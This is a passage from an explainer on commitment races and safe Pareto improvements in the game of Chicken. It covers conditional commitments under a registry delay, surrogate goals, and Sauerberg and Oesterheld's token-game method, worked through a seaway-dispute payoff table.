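2. Anyone who learns a player's decision early can cancel that player's commitment, so players can't gain by announcing that they intend to keep it.
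3. A decision may depend on what happens to commitments that become binding earlier, but not on what happens to later ones.

Two drivers are three minutes from a collision, and the delay is one minute. After one second, A commits to going straight. After two seconds, B does the same, before it has noticed A's commitment. Ordinarily, they would now be certain to crash, but here B can submit the decision "withdraw if A keeps its commitment, and otherwise keep mine".

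B loses nothing by making its decision conditional. If A withdraws its commitment, B gets 3.5 either way. If A keeps it, B gets 1.5 with a conditional decision and 1 with an unconditional one. A can work this out, so it keeps its commitment and goes straight, and B swerves.

The delay also gives the players time to reach a better deal. With the standard payoffs, they get 5 points in total if one swerves and the other goes straight, and 6 if both swerve. If players can transfer points, B can offer to swerve and give A 0.75 points if A swerves too. A would then get 3.75 instead of 3.5, and B would get 2.25 instead of 1.5. A can rely on this offer only if the system has an additional rule that lets an earlier commitment depend on a later one when both players agree.

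The remedy prevents the crash, but the drivers will still race to register, because whoever registers first gets 2 points more than the other. It also works only if players cannot bind themselves outside the system, for example by throwing out a real steering wheel, and cannot leak their decisions. A player could get around the second condition by announcing its decision and hiring a trusted agent to seal and submit it. Someone who expects to play many opponents might also refuse to withdraw, and accept a crash, to build a reputation for ruthlessness.

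A shared clock also doesn't help with the kind of priority that worries Kokotajlo, because two players may have committed to their policies long before they met, without knowing about each other and without any registry recording the commitments.

### Making conflict less costly for both sides

The players could agree to make any conflict less harmful instead of deciding who should yield. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that leaves no player worse off, however they would have played without it, and sometimes leaves at least one player better off. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016 and a 2017 blog post by Tobias Baumann, who coined the term "surrogate goals". A surrogate goal is something a player chooses to care about so that others will threaten it instead of what the player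 really values.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for improvements that rely only on promises others can check afterwards from what the players did. A court could enforce such promises without knowing how the players think.

In one method, the players use a token game. They first promise to carry out a particular real outcome, or a lottery between real outcomes, for each combination of token moves. They then write their moves on slips of paper and turn them over. For the players to choose the same moves as they would in the real game, each player's token payoffs must be a rescaled version of its real ones, so that a real payoff of v becomes mv + b, with m greater than 0.

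The method fails in plain Chicken. Three of the four outcomes are already efficient, meaning that no alternative helps one driver without hurting the other, so the token game must leave their payoffs unchanged. For A, these are 3.5, 3 and 1.5. Any rescaling that leaves two different numbers unchanged must have m = 1 and b = 0, so the payoff for a crash can't change either.

It can work in a version of Chicken with more outcomes. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, melting ice opens a seaway between two countries. Each can claim either the disputed part or the full seaway, by sending its navy or making an announcement. A country that claims the full seaway when the other claims only part provokes international outrage and gets −10. Claiming only the disputed part is therefore always better, which leaves the countries playing Chicken over that part.

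If both countries claimed the full seaway, though, and only one sent its navy, that country would get 8 and the other −1. Their total of 7 is more than they can get from the disputed part alone. The token game uses lotteries over these outcomes to turn each payoff v into 0.6v + 2.

| What the countries would have done | Original payoffs | Token payoffs | How they produce the token payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
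| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 20% both announce; 40% each for 8, −1 and −1, 8 |
| A sends its navy, B announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | Two-thirds chance of 8, −1; one-third chance of −1, 8 |
| A announces, B sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | The same lottery with the roles reversed |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | Half chance of war; half chance that both announce |

The paper lists the last token payoff as −5.5, but its formula gives −4. With either value, the countries gain or break even in every row. They don't have to agree on who deserves the seaway or predict who would have backed down.

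For plain Chicken, Sauerberg and Oesterheld have another method that requires more trust. If both drivers can credibly reveal what they would have done, they can promise to replace a crash with something better and leave the other three outcomes unchanged. Such an improvement exists whenever the players might otherwise reach an inefficient outcome, and a crash is inefficient. For example, the drivers could agree that if both would have gone straight, both will swerve instead. Each then gets 3 rather than 1.

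The drivers must have made their original choices without taking the agreement into account. If they choose after signing it, going straight earns 3.5 against a driver who would have swerved and 3 against one who would have gone straight. Going straight is then better in both cases, so both drivers do it and get 3. That is a good result for them overall, but it isn't a safe improvement for a driver who would have got 3.5 because the other was going to yield. That driver would refuse to sign, for the same reason a player might stay out of Yudkowsky's procedure.

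A milder agreement can even hurt both drivers. Suppose that when both would have gone straight, they swerve only 10% of the time and otherwise crash. This raises the payoff for that outcome from 1 to 1.2. If they then play the new mixed equilibrium, each goes straight 62.5% of the time instead of 50%, and each driver's expected payoff falls from 2.25 to 2.06 because the extra crashes outweigh the benefit of the smaller penalty.

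In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, a driver can reveal a choice that the agreement hasn't influenced because the driver is known to copy a public figure or to follow the advice of a forthcoming paper. A program written and sealed before anyone proposed the agreement might also work. Most human players would find it hard to prove that the agreement hadn't influenced their choice. The token game doesn't require this proof, but it relies on players treating two games with the same structure in the same way, even though one has milder outcomes.

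The players may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. In the seaway dispute, a different token game could rescale only A's payoffs. This would also be a safe Pareto improvement, but A would receive all the benefit. The countries would then have to bargain over how to share the gains, and if they failed to agree, they would return to the original game of Chicken.
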